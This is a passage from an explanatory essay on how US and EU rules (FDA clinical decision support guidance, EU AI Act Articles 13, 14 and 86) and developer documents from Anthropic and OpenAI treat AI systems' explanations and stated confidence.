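US law connects an inspectable basis with regulation in an unusual way. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January by the US Food and Drug Administration, concerns programs that help health professionals decide about patients. Under a law that Congress passed in 2016, such a program doesn't count as a medical device if it meets four criteria:

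1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace of a heartbeat.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

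A program that fails any of these criteria remains a device, and the FDA can require its developer to show that it is safe and effective. The law therefore doesn't ban recommendations without reasons. It allows lighter regulation when professionals can review the basis for a recommendation, and relies on the FDA when they can't. This is close to treating a reason and a well-tested score as alternatives.

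The FDA's idea of a "basis" includes both. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how the software performed in clinical studies, including any patient groups for whom its performance is untested or highly variable. It also recommends that the software show relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing or unexpected data. In one example, a program lists treatments for kidney failure, shows how the patient's details match the criteria in the clinical guidelines, and reports any expected information missing from the record.

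Such a program would report to the nurse, who counts as a health professional under the guidance, that it had no test of the child's kidney function, which amounts to an uncertainty explanation. But the FDA doesn't recommend that the program state its probability of being right, so it could give her a good reason for doubt without stating any confidence.

The FDA doesn't think professionals can review the basis of a recommendation in an emergency, because they are unlikely to have time. It also warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure. A program that uses a patient's blood pressure, smoking and other facts to predict future heart trouble may be exempt from device regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours won't be. The National Law Review points out that "time-critical" could describe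 many situations in health care.

This exception makes sense because checking a reason takes time. Someone who has to act within one minute can't use a reason that takes five minutes to read, so testing the software beforehand is the better safeguard. The FDA also keeps programs that advise patients or caregivers within the definition of a device, however clear the reasons they give. A parent may have plenty of time to read a reason but not the training to judge it.

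The guidance isn't binding, and developers can use other approaches that satisfy the law. The FDA suggests that some developers may need to test whether professionals can use the information. It is much easier to show that a nurse could review the basis for a dose than to show that she does, and people in experiments often left links unopened, so this testing would be worth doing routinely.

### The EU's AI Act

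The European Union's AI Act places most of its demands on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists some of these, including systems used in hiring and in judging whether people can repay loans. Others, including many medical devices, are high-risk because EU product laws listed in Annex I cover them.

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's current text, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must state how accurate it is and what could affect that accuracy. They must also describe its performance for specific groups "when appropriate" and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The duty to report accuracy has no such qualification, so the requirement for tested performance is stronger than the one for reasons behind individual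 answers.

*Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override it. Developers can provide explanations to help them do this, but the article doesn't require a reason for every output. It also doesn't require evidence that overseers catch errors, although in many of the experiments with explanations, people accepted most of an AI's mistakes.

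*Article 86* gives people affected by a decision based on the output of an Annex III system the right to ask the organisation that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The woman who was refused a loan could use this right to find out about the debt. A patient harmed by a dosing program that is high-risk only as a medical device couldn't, because such devices fall under Annex I, which the article doesn't cover.

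The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers the decision, not the AI's stated confidence. A bank could explain that it refused a loan because of an unpaid debt without explaining why its AI put the risk of default at 90%. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people must learn enough to challenge a decision effectively. A commentary published by AlgoSoc predicts that Article 86 will have limited practical impact, partly because EU data protection law already contains a similar right. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

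None of this applies in practice yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

| Provision | Systems covered | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | Products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | Annex III, except critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 on paper, 2 December 2027 in practice |

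Article 86 has two dates because the omnibus postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, but not the article itself. In the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on the proposal, officials explained that the article would have no practical effect until those rules applied, because no system would count as high-risk before then. Many older systems will be exempt for longer, because the rules on high-risk systems will generally cover a system already in use only if its design changes significantly. Public authorities' systems, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

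### What developers ask of their models

Most conversations with chatbots fall outside these rules, so much depends on how developers want their models to express doubt. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants the model to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant, to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and not to lie about its reasoning. But these standards don't oblige Claude to give a reason each time it says how sure it is.

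OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Its first version, from May 2024, ranked answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. The ranking doesn't consider whether an answer includes a reason, so a correct drug dose ranks the same with or without a dosing table to support it. The rules for intelligence analysts, climate scientists and medical reviewers also call for reasons for the confidence they state.

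In 2025, OpenAI added a rule of thumb that models should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. This favours reasons over bare scores. Learning that the chatbot has no information about the child's kidneys would change what the nurse does, while a figure of 85% would not.
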